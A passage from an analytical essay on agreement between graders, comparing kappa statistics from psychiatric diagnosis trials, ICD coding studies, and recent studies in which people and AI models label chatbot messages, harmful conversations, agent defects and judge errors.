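The argument over standards began before the results came out. Helena Kraemer and colleagues, who were working on the trials, wrote that a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 was a realistic goal and one between 0.2 and 0.4 would be acceptable. They considered anything above 0.8 almost miraculous. They argued mainly that psychiatry shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than the rest of medicine, and cited studies in which doctors examined the same patients twice. Kappas in those studies were 0.36 to 0.60 for detecting anaemia by looking at the lining of the eyelid,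 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections in children, and 0.07 to 0.26 for pelvic examinations.

A critic writing in Psychiatric Times accused them of lowering their standards because they expected bad results. By the traditional standards the critic cites, a kappa above 0.8 is good, one above 0.6 is fair and anything lower is poor. Spitzer and other DSM-III developers objected too. They pointed out that the researchers who studied skin infections had described their own kappas as poor, so the study was weak evidence that medicine accepts such values. They also argued that the 0.66 from DSM-III's separate interviews showed that ordinary clinicians could do better.

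The table shows how three of the kappas in this dispute would be rated on each scale: DSM-III's Axis I and Axis II results from separate interviews, and the DSM-5 result for depression in adults. The first row uses Kirk and Kutchins's reconstruction.

| Scale | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and Fleiss | Satisfactory or fair | Fair or poor | Poor |
| Landis and Koch | Substantial | Moderate | Fair |
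| Psychiatric Times | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Clarke and colleagues | Very good | Good | Questionable |

Kraemer and colleagues replied that the older standards dated from a time when researchers had little experience with kappa. They also narrowed their claim, saying that kappas between 0.2 and 0.4 might be acceptable for rare disorders, where a small amount of random error can hide a weak signal. Higher agreement, they said, might require specialists, biological tests or several interviews over time. In the published trials, Clarke and colleagues called the 0.2 to 0.4 range "questionable" and set a goal of at least 0.4.

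Rarity can lower kappa, but it doesn't explain the most important result, a kappa of 0.28 for major depression, which clinicians diagnosed in 19% to 37% of patients at the four adult sites. Agreement can also be good when a disorder is rare. In Toronto, only about 4% of patients had borderline personality disorder, yet kappa was 0.75. Rarity better explains the result for antisocial personality disorder, since about 3% of patients had it and kappa was 0.21.

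The comparison with other medical examinations is also less reassuring than it looks. A doctor who suspects anaemia from a patient's eyelids can order a blood test, so an unreliable first impression may do little harm. A psychiatrist who suspects depression has no equivalent test, and the best available check is to see the patient again, as the editorial recommends for doubtful cases. The DSM-5 trials didn't measure whether repeated interviews by one clinician improve reliability. If they do, a kappa of 0.28 would be more tolerable for a first impression than for a final diagnosis.

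I find it hard to see how any single cut-off could settle this.

A diagnosis with a kappa of 0.3 could be reliable enough for choosing who gets a second interview but far too unreliable for prescribing a drug with serious side effects.

### Why the two trials can't be compared directly

DSM-III's kappa of 0.66 and DSM-5's 0.28 for depression don't show that psychiatric diagnosis got worse, because DSM-III's figure is for agreement on classes of diagnosis and DSM-5's is for agreement on a specific diagnosis. For example, kappa was 0.54 both for personality disorders in DSM-III's separate interviews and for borderline personality disorder in DSM-5. The DSM-III clinicians only had to agree that the patient had some personality disorder, while the DSM-5 clinicians had to agree on a particular one, which is usually harder.

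DSM-III's major affective disorders, with a kappa of 0.65, also included more than one diagnosis, among them major depression and bipolar disorder. Two clinicians who disagreed about which of these two a patient had would have counted as agreeing under DSM-III, but as disagreeing about both diagnoses under DSM-5.

The trials also selected patients differently. Clinicians in the DSM-III trials chose their own patients, and the developers had to trust them to work independently and report every result. This sampling was not random, although Regier and colleagues describe it that way, and clinicians who choose their own cases may favour clear ones. The DSM-5 researchers recruited from consecutive patients, kept those with unclear or multiple problems, and randomly assigned the clinicians. These differences would tend to make the DSM-5 kappas lower, even if clinicians were equally good at diagnosis.

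DSM-III also had a strict hierarchy, in which a more severe disorder such as schizophrenia ruled out a milder one such as generalized anxiety disorder. Later editions removed much of this hierarchy because it discarded useful information about patients, so clinicians in the DSM-5 trials could list several disorders for one patient and had more opportunities to disagree.

The DSM-III figures are much less certain. Only three of its diagnostic groups included 25 or more cases, and the developers published no confidence intervals. Kraemer and colleagues called the overall kappa of 0.66 uninterpretable because kappa varied so much between diagnoses. That seems too strong, since an average can still be informative, but it is a poor guide to agreement on any particular disorder.

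A fair comparison would score the same interviews by exact diagnosis and by class, as with the 100 transcripts. The published DSM-5 kappas aren't enough to do this, because they show how often the second clinician confirmed a diagnosis of depression but not how often a clinician who rejected it chose another mood disorder.

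## How does agreement change from broad to specific disease codes?

The DSM-III and DSM-5 trials measured agreement at different levels, which makes them hard to compare. Studies that use the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's system for recording diagnoses and causes of death, can avoid this problem. Each ICD code shows which broader groups it belongs to, so researchers can score the same pair of codes at every level.

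### How a code is built

In ICD-10, the tenth revision, F33.0 is the code for recurrent depression when the current episode is mild.

| Part of the code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F | Mental and behavioural disorders (the chapter) |
| F3 | Mood disorders (the block F30 to F39) |
| F33 | Recurrent depressive disorder |
| F33.0 | The current episode is mild |

Other codes work in much the same way. According to *Network Analysis of Legg–Calve–Perthes Disease and Its Comorbidities*, a study of a childhood hip disorder, ICD-10 has 22 chapters, divided into blocks of three-character codes. Each three-character code stands for one condition, and further characters can specify its cause, site or severity.

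Suppose one clinician records F33.0 and another records F33.1, a moderate episode. They agree on the first three characters but not the fourth. If the second clinician had recorded F32.0, a single mild episode, they would agree only on F3. Both codes end in 0 for mild, but that doesn't count as a match because the characters before it differ. Kappa can rise or fall between levels, as it can when labels are merged, but it falls with added detail in all the studies below that calculate it at several levels.

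Codes that are far apart in the tree can still describe nearly the same thing. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital note that mentions a tumour of the right kidney but not whether it is malignant. The right code could be C64 (malignant), D30.0 (benign) or D41.0 (uncertain). Two coders who choose C64 and D30.0 agree about the organ, but their codes match only at the chapter level, because ICD-10 separates malignant from benign tumours before it divides them by location.

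### The ICD-10 field trials

The World Health Organization tested its draft guidelines for mental disorders in about 40 countries, and Üstün, Sartorius and colleagues reported the results in *Progress toward achieving a common language in psychiatry* (1993). *The ICD-10 clinical field trial for mental and behavioral disorders* (1994) then compared results from Canada and the United States with those from the other countries. In Canada and the United States, 96 clinicians assessed 491 patients, and in the other countries, 472 clinicians assessed 1,969. At least two clinicians independently assessed each patient, and each clinician could list up to six diagnoses.

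| Level | Example | Kappa, Canada and US | Kappa, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two characters | F3 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Three characters | F33 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Four characters | F33.0 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Going from two characters to four lowered kappa by 0.24 in Canada and the US and by 0.21 elsewhere. The level mattered more than the region, since kappa never differed by more than 0.10 between the two groups of clinicians. If the North Americans had published only their two-character kappa (0.76) and everyone else only their four-character kappa (0.62), the North Americans would have looked more reliable, even though their kappa was lower at every level.

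According to the 1994 comparison, much of the gap between regions came from the number of diagnoses. North American clinicians listed an average of 2.1 per assessment, compared with 1.7 for the others, so they had more opportunities to disagree. The comparison also describes North American reliability as similar to that in the DSM-III trials. Those trials scored classes of disorder, so the two-character kappa is the closest equivalent.

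A second trial tested stricter criteria that the World Health Organization had written for researchers. In the Korean part of the trial, Rhi, Kwon and colleagues (1995) studied 279 patients and found kappas of 0.74 to 0.91 for two-character codes. For three-character codes, kappas ranged from 0.64 to 0.90, except for schizotypal disorder (F21). Agreement on four-character codes was lower for mood disorders.

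The full trial involved 942 clinicians and researchers in 32 countries. *Progress toward achieving a common language in psychiatry, II* (1995) reports lower reliability for milder mood disorders and for some polymorphic psychotic disorders, in which symptoms change quickly. Psychology Rocks' *What is ICD-11?*, a teaching page and so a weaker source, gives a kappa of 0.3 for mild recurrent depression (F33.0).

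Agreement on mild depression is probably low because the fourth character of F33.0 records severity, which has no natural dividing line. Two clinicians can form almost the same impression of a patient, yet one codes the depression as mild and the other as moderate. Clearer rules seem to help, since agreement was higher with the research criteria than with the ordinary guidelines.

### Hospital coders and family doctors

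Hospital coders usually work from documents instead of examining patients. *Kodierübungen im Medizinstudium* ("coding exercises in medical school"; Stausberg and Lehmann, 2005) compared students' codes with reference codes. Of the students' final codes, 59.3% were correct, but 91.5% were in the right chapter. Completeness, which is similar to recall, was 58.0% for final codes and 87.7% for chapters.

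Professionals also agree much less on final codes than on chapters. In one study, 27 hospital medical managers coded 34 discharge letters and 13 coding specialists coded 12. Another study covered 209 general practitioners and 8,877 patients. The table gives kappa for the principal diagnosis in the hospital letters and for the problems the general practitioners managed.

| Coding task | Chapter | Three characters | Final code |
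|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge letters, medical managers | 0.71 | not given | 0.27 |
| Discharge letters, coding specialists | 0.72 | not given | 0.42 |
| General practice, chronic problems | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| General practice, new problems | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Pairs of specialists agreed on the chapter about as often as pairs of managers, but they agreed on the final code more often, 46.8% of the time compared with 29.2%. Within-category agreement, the share of pairs agreeing on the chapter that also agreed on the final code, was 58% for specialists and 37% for managers. The two groups coded different letters, which could explain some of the gap.

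The specialists' within-category agreement of 58% is more impressive than the 64% (59 out of 92) that graders A and B reached on the 100 transcripts, because an ICD chapter contains far more codes than a transcript category has labels. Each transcript category has only two, so guessing would produce the same label about half the time.

In ICD-11, the newest revision, a coder can add detail by attaching further codes to a main "stem" code. *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* describes an exam in which Chinese hospital coders coded 25 cases. They got the stem code right 92.2% of the time and the whole entry right 82.9% of the time. Levels based on the number of characters in a code would not show this difference, so a report has to base its levels on how the classification adds detail.

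### What a single coefficient hides

*Comparison of ICD coding between mortality statistics and study-intern retrospective re-coding* compares official German causes of death with codes that researchers assigned again for their own study. The weighted kappa is 0.67, but many different patterns of disagreement could produce that value, so the counts at each level are more informative.

| Most specific level at which the codes matched | Causes of death | Share | Share matching at this level or better |
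|---|---|---|---|
| Full code | 219 | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Three characters | 42 | 10.3% | 64.3% |
| Diagnosis group | 21 | 5.2% | 69.5% |
| Chapter | 49 | 12.1% | 81.5% |
| No match | 75 | 18.5% | |

Suppose each level were worth a quarter of a point, so that a full match earned 1 and a match on the chapter alone earned 0.25. The average credit would be 0.67 before any correction for chance. Two other coders could earn the same average by agreeing completely on 273 of the 406 causes and choosing different chapters for the other 133. They would agree on the exact cause of death more often, but they would disagree on the chapter in 33% of cases instead of 18.5%.

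The overall figure also hides differences between diseases. Weighted kappa was 0.88 for cancers and other tumours but 0.69 for cardiovascular disease.

*Reliability of coding causes of death with ICD-10 in Germany* (Winkler, Ott and Becher, 2009) compared how two official offices coded 372 death certificates. Its kappa of 0.69 is close to the 0.67 above, but it measures agreement on chapters only. The offices chose the same chapter for 78.2% of the deaths and the same three-character code for 56%.

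### AI coders

Scoring each level of the code separately also shows what an AI coder has learned. Lenz and colleagues tested eight open-weight language models on 2,024 short tumour descriptions from a German hospital, using the codes in the hospital's records as reference labels. They then trained the models on more than 500,000 questions and answers built from public coding catalogues, and tested them again. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best.

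| | Full code correct | First three characters correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.4% to 24% | 31% to 74% |
| After training | 41% to 58% | 73% to 83% |

Training raised the best three-character score by nine points and the best full-code score by 34. Some of the models could therefore already place most tumours in roughly the right group, and training mainly improved their choice of specific codes. Some of the remaining errors arose because the short descriptions lacked information that the hospital staff had when they chose the reference codes. For example, no coder could reliably choose between C64, D30.0 and D41.0 for the kidney tumour from the description alone.

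*Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding Using Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Clinical Data* (Cook, Wyatt and colleagues, 2026) added a stricter level, at which the model had to choose the right code and identify the part of the patient's chart that supported it. The model's F1 score was 0.864 for the broad category, 0.704 for the exact code and 0.629 for the exact code with the right evidence. The last drop comes from correct codes that the model justified with the wrong part of the chart.

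These scores may not carry over to real hospitals. The test charts were synthetic and came from the same process as the training charts, so the model could have done well partly by learning patterns specific to that process. The researchers also worked for the companies Veradigm and Snowflake, which is another reason to want an independent test on real notes.

*Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* reports an F1 of 0.87 for gpt-oss-120B, counting only the first three characters of each code. That score is more comparable to the 0.864 for broad categories than to the 0.704 for exact codes. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the two models coded different conditions from different notes.

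### Recoding a record or examining the patient again

Two people who code the same record see the same facts, whereas clinicians who examine a patient separately may hear different answers. Other things being equal, agreement should therefore be higher between the coders, as it was in the *DSM-III field trials* when clinicians shared an interview.

*Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients* (Misset, Nakache and colleagues, 2008) provides some evidence from hospital records. Two outside doctors, who saw only the record, coded each of 100 French records that the treating doctors had already coded. For acute respiratory failure, kappa was 0.42 between the two outside doctors, but only 0.26 and 0.25 between each of them and the treating doctor. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the confidence intervals overlap and the outside doctors did not agree with each other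 unusually well about shock.

Higher agreement between the outsiders doesn't make them more accurate. Misset and colleagues think the treating doctor was more likely to be right, because the record may not have captured the diagnosis properly.

A shared record doesn't guarantee high agreement either. All three doctors in the French study chose the same code only 18% of the time, and the overall kappa was 0.26. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) gave identical written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries. The doctors chose from a list of only 30 disorders, and the researchers merged some related diagnoses before scoring. Krippendorff's alpha was still only 0.48, meaning two doctors agreed about 55% of the time. Doctors with more experience did no better.

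Agreement depended heavily on the case. For the bipolar case, 94% of doctors matched the reference diagnosis, compared with 37% to 54% for the three schizophrenia cases, so a different selection of cases could have produced a much higher or lower alpha. Similarly, the hospital specialists' 0.42 for final codes isn't evidence that letters are harder to diagnose from than patients, even though the ICD-10 trials found higher kappas at four characters, because the specialists were coding different illnesses and had many more codes to choose from.

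### The level depends on the use

National statistics often need only broad groups. A paper on ICD-11, *a transformative innovation to clinical coding for better data and less burden*, describes population statistics for common conditions as less demanding than recording a patient's condition in detail. Researchers can also choose to discard detail, as in the hip disorder study, which cut its codes to three characters and so reduced 1,515 codes to a more manageable 474.

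Even chapter totals need checking, since 18.5% of the German causes of death were in a different chapter in the official statistics than in the researchers' coding. Some of these differences will cancel out in the totals, but they still matter to a researcher who needs to know which people died of heart disease.

A researcher selecting patients with septicaemia needs good agreement on that one diagnosis. In the French records, kappa for any code beginning with A41 (septicaemia) was between 0.69 and 0.77, compared with 0.26 overall. The records might therefore be good enough for a study of septicaemia in general.

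Payment can require much more precision. French hospitals' funding depends heavily on the principal diagnosis, and both outside doctors matched the treating doctor's choice for only 34% of patients. If an insurer paid more for acute kidney failure with tubular necrosis (N17.0) than for unspecified acute kidney failure (N17.9), two coders who agreed on N17 but chose different last characters would send different bills.

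## How well do graders agree on labels for AI behaviour?

Researchers can score labels for AI behaviour at several levels, as they do with ICD codes, if the taxonomy has levels and they publish a result for each. Of five studies from 2025 and 2026 that measure agreement on AI behaviour or closely related material, only one reported a result for each level, and the messages it labelled did not come from an AI model.

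### The same labels at two levels

Wang, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feeling Better*, argue that a chatbot for emotional support should help users cope on their own as well as comfort them. To find out how often supporters already do this, they had an AI model label 300 messages from ESConv, a collection of 1,300 support conversations. The model chose one of ten functions for each message, and the researchers sorted the functions into three groups.

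| Group | Functions |
|---|---|
| Relief | Validation and comfort |
| Capability | Reappraisal (seeing a problem differently), problem-solving, self-efficacy, social connection, boundaries and safety |
| Process | Exploration, self-disclosure, information, other |

The functions correspond to the labels used for the 100 transcripts, and the groups correspond to the categories. To check consistency, the researchers compared four sets of labels for 40 of the messages. The first model supplied two sets, producing the second without seeing its earlier answers. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro supplied one set each, and no person labelled any messages. The last two columns below come from the raw agreement rates that Wang, Young and colleagues published for each pair.

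| Pair of label sets | Kappa, ten functions | Kappa, three groups | Different function | Different function, same group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, its repeat | 0.660 | 0.695 | 11 | 3 |
| First model, GPT-5.5 | 0.751 | 0.733 | 8 | 1 |
| First model, DeepSeek | 0.547 | 0.655 | 15 | 6 |
| Repeat, GPT-5.5 | 0.696 | 0.845 | 10 | 6 |
| Repeat, DeepSeek | 0.553 | 0.646 | 15 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5, DeepSeek | 0.577 | 0.724 | 14 | 7 |
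| Mean kappa or total | 0.631 | 0.716 | 73 | 29 |

Average kappa rises from 0.63 for functions to 0.72 for groups. Half credit for a near miss would give about 0.67. These differences are much smaller than the gap between 0.45 and 0.84 for graders A and B, because most of the disagreements here are between labels in different groups. Only 29 of the 73 disagreements (40%) are within a group, compared with 33 of 41 on the 100 transcripts.

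The paper instead concludes that most disagreements stay within a group, counting 31 of 57 within a group and 26 across groups. Those counts don't match its published coefficients. The six pairs make 240 comparisons, so 57 disagreements would imply an average kappa of about 0.71 for functions, not the published 0.63. With only 26 disagreements across groups, the average kappa for groups would be about 0.83, not the published 0.72. The total of 73 fits both published averages, so it is probably correct.

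One of the paper's examples has a similar problem. It lists validation versus self-efficacy as a common confusion within a group, but validation belongs to the relief group and self-efficacy to the capability group. No disagreement can fall within relief, because that group has only one function. The paper's main result about the corpus is that 43% of messages served a capability function. If the models often confuse comforting someone with building their confidence, that percentage depends on which model does the labelling.

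The groups still capture some real confusion between functions. Merging the functions removes 40% of the observed disagreement but only about 21% of the disagreement expected by chance, so by Schouten's test, kappa should rise, and on average it does. Kappa between the first model and GPT-5.5 falls from 0.751 to 0.733, even though their raw agreement rises from 80% to 82.5%. Merging removes only one of their eight disagreements, too few to offset the higher chance agreement.

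The first model also disagreed with itself on 11 of the 40 messages, more often than it disagreed with GPT-5.5. Even a good taxonomy can't make a grader agree very well with others if its own answers to the same question vary.

Forty messages are too few for firm conclusions. The 95% margin of error around a typical kappa in the table is roughly 0.18, twice the average gain from merging, and the six pairs aren't independent because they all use the same messages. The sample also provides almost no evidence about rare functions. Boundaries and safety, the function a safety evaluator would care about most, was the main function of only one of the 300 messages, so a random sample of 40 would probably not include it.

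Wang, Young and colleagues have released 100 further ESConv contexts so that others can generate chatbot replies and label the replies in the same way. They have not yet reported results from this test.

### Following a detailed definition

Content moderation is closer to the work of a safety evaluator. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026), of Cisco, point out that most moderation taxonomies define each category of harm in a sentence or two, which leaves graders to settle the hard cases themselves. Berlin and Swanda replaced the short definitions with long documents they call constitutions. The one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines and includes required elements, decision rules and worked examples.

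Human annotators and AI models then applied the same constitutions to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. For each category, they decided separately whether the conversation contained harmful intent and whether it contained harmful content. The researchers compared three of the human annotators with three AI models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) on intent by measuring how often each group was not unanimous.

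| Category | People not unanimous | AI models not unanimous | Pairwise agreement, people | Pairwise agreement, AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% | 79.9% | 94.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% | 98.5% | 99.1% |

The last two columns follow from the first two. When three graders answer a yes/no question and aren't unanimous, one disagrees with the other two, so exactly two of the three pairs disagree.

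Berlin and Swanda don't correct for chance, but the raw agreement they report for non-violent crime sets an upper limit on Fleiss' kappa, which does. Fleiss' kappa calculates chance agreement from the graders' pooled answers, so on a yes/no question it is at least 50%. The human annotators' kappa therefore can't be higher than (0.799 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.60, and the AI models' can't be higher than 0.89. For the other two categories the limits are too high to be useful, and the near-perfect raw agreement could partly reflect how seldom graders answered yes. The difference between people and AI models on harassment is only about two conversations out of 392.

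The researchers then looked at the 91 cases where most human annotators disagreed with most of the AI models about intent, and found that the annotators had made two kinds of mistake. Some flagged anything that looked harmful, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the decision rules. Annotators also chose a single related category for a conversation when they were supposed to answer yes or no for every category. For example, they might put a conversation about fraud under "financial harm" and answer "no" for non-violent crime.

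An annotator who does this may have understood the conversation well. Yes/no scoring counts the conversation as a missed crime, but a score that checked only whether both graders had found some kind of harm would count it as a match. Berlin and Swanda don't say how many of the 91 cases involved sibling categories, so their results don't show how much a broader score would have helped the human annotators. Changing the form might work better than changing the score, because an annotator who has to answer the question about crime before moving on can't skip it when another category seems to fit.

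AI models don't have this problem when they judge each category in a separate request, as they did here, but their answers depend heavily on how the category is defined. When GPT-5.4 labelled the HarmBench conversations using six different definitions of non-violent crime, including those of four published taxonomies, any two definitions led to different answers on 21% to 59% of conversations. For hate speech, the six definitions and the human labels all differed by 2% or less. "Non-violent crime" covers anything from copyright infringement to making drugs, and a short definition can't specify which of these count. HarmBench's tags divide the same material between illegal activity, cybercrime, chemical and biological harm, and copyright. Two evaluations can therefore report results for what sounds like the same category while counting quite different conversations.

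Longer definitions made AI models agree more often when labelling WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. On harassment intent, GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 disagreed on 22.9 conversations per 1,000 when both used a one-paragraph definition and 0.4 per 1,000 when both used the full constitution, the 57-fold improvement reported in the paper's abstract. These rates call for some caution because the researchers weighted their sample to resemble ordinary traffic, in which nearly all conversations are harmless and easy to label. The frontier models still disagreed 191 times. The researchers checked a random selection of these disagreements by hand and found that most involved real ambiguity, with each model citing a different rule from the same document.

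The comparison with people probably favours the AI models, because AI helped write the constitutions and the researchers used separate data to revise them wherever AI models disagreed. Nobody made similar revisions for human readers. The three AI models may also agree because they make the same mistakes. Cisco has not released the constitutions, which contain detailed examples of harmful behaviour, so outsiders can't repeat the test with other annotators. The test is still good evidence that people given a 300-line definition don't necessarily follow it.

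### Type and severity of a defect

Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, studied the instructions for seven AI agents that handle software tickets. Claude audited the instructions and found 51 inconsistencies. In the most serious one, an agent was supposed to write a field called "priority_score", but the next agent was supposed to look for "fix_priority". Calboreanu sorted the inconsistencies into seven types and rated each one high, medium or low in severity.

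He then tested his labels on a sample of 18 defects. Four AI models labelled each defect independently, and their most common answer counted as the second grader's label.

| | Matches out of 18 | Kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of defect | 15 | 0.80 | 0.56 to 1.00 |
| Severity | 13 | 0.46 | 0.01 to 0.81 |

Type and severity are separate scales, so their kappas don't show how agreement changes when graders move from a category to a label. The panel matched Calboreanu on only two fewer defects for severity than for type. Much of the large gap between the kappas comes from chance agreement, which was about 49% for severity and 16% for type, because severity has only three levels and most defects are medium. With 15 matches on severity and the same chance agreement, kappa would have been about 0.67. The confidence intervals also overlap between 0.56 and 0.81. Calboreanu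 is probably right that severity takes more judgement, but 18 defects are too few to establish it.

The severity kappa also counts near misses as full disagreements, although severity is an ordered scale and partial credit would make sense. Calboreanu notes that a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit, would be higher.

In all three disagreements about type, the panel chose "misleading text", a type for passages that contradict each other, where Calboreanu had chosen a more specific type. Two of these defects were errors in a formula or in timing, and the third was an outdated reference to the ticket system. This suggests that the definition of misleading text is too broad. An evaluator could fix that by rewriting the definition, without merging any types.

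The 0.80 comes from an easier task than reading a transcript, because the panel saw a written description of each defect and didn't have to find it. The second grader was also the majority view of four models, which was probably more consistent than any one model's view. Calboreanu says the panel doesn't replace a human second grader.

He also cites Cemri and colleagues, who had several people label failures in multi-agent AI systems using a taxonomy of 14 failure modes and reported a kappa of 0.88. He describes this figure as agreement on the 14 modes, not on broader groups of them, and uses it as a reference point for method instead of comparing it directly with his own. That caution is sensible, because a kappa of 0.88 with 14 labels would be far higher than the hospital coders' 0.42 or the ICD-10 clinicians' 0.62. How strong it is as evidence also depends on how many cases the graders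 labelled and whether they had discussed similar ones beforehand.

### The same verdict or the same cause?

When researchers say that an AI judge agrees with a person, they often mean only that both gave the same verdict, such as pass or fail. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on verdicts and, separately, on the causes of mistaken verdicts. They collected 931 attempts by AI agents at tasks on an Android phone. Two to four people watched each attempt and judged whether it succeeded, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time. About 53% of the attempts succeeded, so chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa about 0.77.

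The researchers then had AI judges grade the same attempts, testing six judging methods with five AI models each. The 30 combinations matched the final human verdict between 76.4% and 90.9% of the time. The published error rates imply kappas, which correct for chance agreement, of about 0.54 for the worst combination and 0.82 for the best. These are only 9 to 23 points below the raw agreement rates because the verdicts are almost evenly split.

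Graders who always agree that an agent misbehaved may still disagree on how to label the misbehaviour. Graders A and B found misbehaviour in all 100 transcripts and chose the same label in 59 of them.

Judges with the same accuracy can also make opposite mistakes. On a subset of the phone tasks, judges based on GPT-5.2 and Qwen were both 88.8% accurate. But when the GPT-5.2 judge said an attempt had succeeded, it was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the Qwen judge. An evaluator who wanted to catch failures would have good reason to prefer the GPT-5.2 judge, despite their equal accuracy.

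To find out why judges go wrong, the researchers collected attempts where at least four of five judging methods had given the wrong verdict. They found 48 for judges based on GPT-5-mini and 78 for judges based on Qwen, with 22 in both groups, and sorted them by cause into seven categories. For example, some judges looked only at the last screenshot and missed a folder the agent had created earlier. Others accepted any car park when the task was to find the nearest one.

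Two people independently labelled a random 30 of these errors and chose the same cause for 29, giving a kappa of 0.957. They disagreed on one error, which one person attributed to a screen that looked right and the other to a condition in the task that the judge had missed.

This is the highest agreement in any of the five studies, but part of it comes from the two labellers knowing the true outcome before they started. Four of the seven causes explain why a judge failed to recognise a success, and the other three explain why a judge accepted a failure, so knowing the outcome narrowed the choice to one group. Two people who knew the group but guessed the cause at their usual rates would have scored a kappa of roughly 0.3, not 0.

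The results within each group avoid this problem. The two people agreed on all ten missed successes and on 19 of the 20 accepted failures (kappa 0.92 for the latter), so they agreed closely on the specific cause even without the help of knowing the outcome. Wang, Gu and colleagues attribute this to defining the causes by concrete, observable behaviour, which seems plausible. Whether a folder appears in an earlier screenshot is largely a question of fact, while whether an agent concealed something can depend on what it knew and chose to leave out. The sample is small, though, and 29 matches out of 30 is compatible with a long-run agreement rate of about 83% to 99%.

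### 96% agreement and an alpha of 0.10

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that behave as if they were human, such as by claiming to have had a childhood. The paper treats this as a safety issue because users may trust such a chatbot too much or become attached to it. Its taxonomy has 14 behaviours in four categories: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of internal states, and relationship-building.

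A program counted one behaviour, the use of words like "I" and "we". For the other 13, the researchers recruited 37 professional raters to check 924 chatbot messages. Three raters read each message and the user's message before it, then said whether a behaviour was present. Here are the results for five behaviours. The last column is an estimate, calculated from the other two, of how often raters gave the less common answer.

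| Behaviour | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | Less common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reference to a relationship with the user | 95.6% | 0.10 | 3% |
| Claim to have personal relationships | 91.8% | 0.49 | 9% |
| Claim to have a personal history | 87.5% | 0.62 | 21% |
| Validation of the user's feelings or opinions | 69.9% | 0.27 | 29% |
| Empathy | 55.6% | 0.11 | About half |

The first behaviour, a chatbot referring explicitly to a friendship or romance with the user, has the highest raw agreement of all 13 and the lowest alpha. Raters almost never saw it, so most of their agreement consists of shared "no" answers, as in the earlier run of transcripts with little deception. When one rater did see it, a second rater saw it too only about 12% of the time. An evaluator measuring how often chatbots call themselves a user's friend therefore could not rely on a single rater's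 "yes".

Alpha for empathy is almost the same, but rarity can't be the reason, because raters answered "yes" and "no" about equally often. They disagreed about what empathy looks like. A rater was only slightly more likely to see empathy in a message if another rater had seen it (56%) than if the other had not (44%). Reporting only the two alphas would hide this difference. For explicit references, the evaluator needs more examples before drawing any conclusion, while for empathy a clearer definition would probably help more.

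Rare behaviours don't always have low alphas. Chatbots' claims to have friends or family were also uncommon, but their alpha was 0.49. Raters can usually point to the words that make such a claim. Alpha averaged 0.46 for the three kinds of personhood claim that people rated, 0.44 for the three kinds of claim to have a body, 0.26 for internal states and 0.17 for relationship-building. All 13 alphas are below 0.67, the minimum that Krippendorff's convention sets for even tentative conclusions.

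Ibrahim and colleagues used AI judges for their main evaluation and report that the judges agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, and sometimes better. This gives reasonable grounds for trusting the judges' labels for claims about personal history, but weaker grounds for empathy, where the human raters agreed less with each other.

The study's main finding is that all four chatbots tested showed relationship-building behaviours more than any other kind, but this category also has the least reliable labels. The researchers report how often the chatbots showed behaviours in each category, but they give rater agreement only for the separate behaviours, so the averages above don't show how well raters agree on a category. If one rater marks a message as empathy and another marks it as validation, they disagree about both behaviours but agree that the chatbot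 was building a relationship. Agreement on the category could therefore be much better than 0.17, or it could be no better if the raters disagree about whether ordinary politeness counts. Someone with the individual ratings could find out by counting a category as present whenever a rater marked any behaviour in it.

The researchers also tested their results in an experiment with 1,101 people, and those who talked to a more human-like chatbot perceived it as more human-like. That supports the validity of the evaluation as a whole, but it doesn't show that raters can tell empathy from validation.

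### How much had someone already worked out?

The five studies use different taxonomies, graders and coefficients, and their graders received very different amounts of help, so ranking the studies by score would be misleading.

| Study | What graders worked from | What they chose | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | The attempt, its true outcome and the AI judges' reasoning | One of seven causes | Kappa 0.96 |
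| Calboreanu | A description of the defect | One of seven types | Kappa 0.80 |
| Wang, Young and colleagues | One message and up to two before it | One of ten functions | Kappa 0.55 to 0.75 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | One message and the user's message before it | Yes or no for each behaviour | Alpha 0.10 to 0.62 |
| Berlin and Swanda | A whole conversation and a long definition | Yes or no for each category | Not given; at most 0.60 for people on non-violent crime |

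Agreement was highest in the two studies where someone had already established that something was wrong. The studies differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that the extra information raised agreement, but it very likely did. Graders who read raw transcripts have to notice the misbehaviour before they can label it, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how often they will agree.

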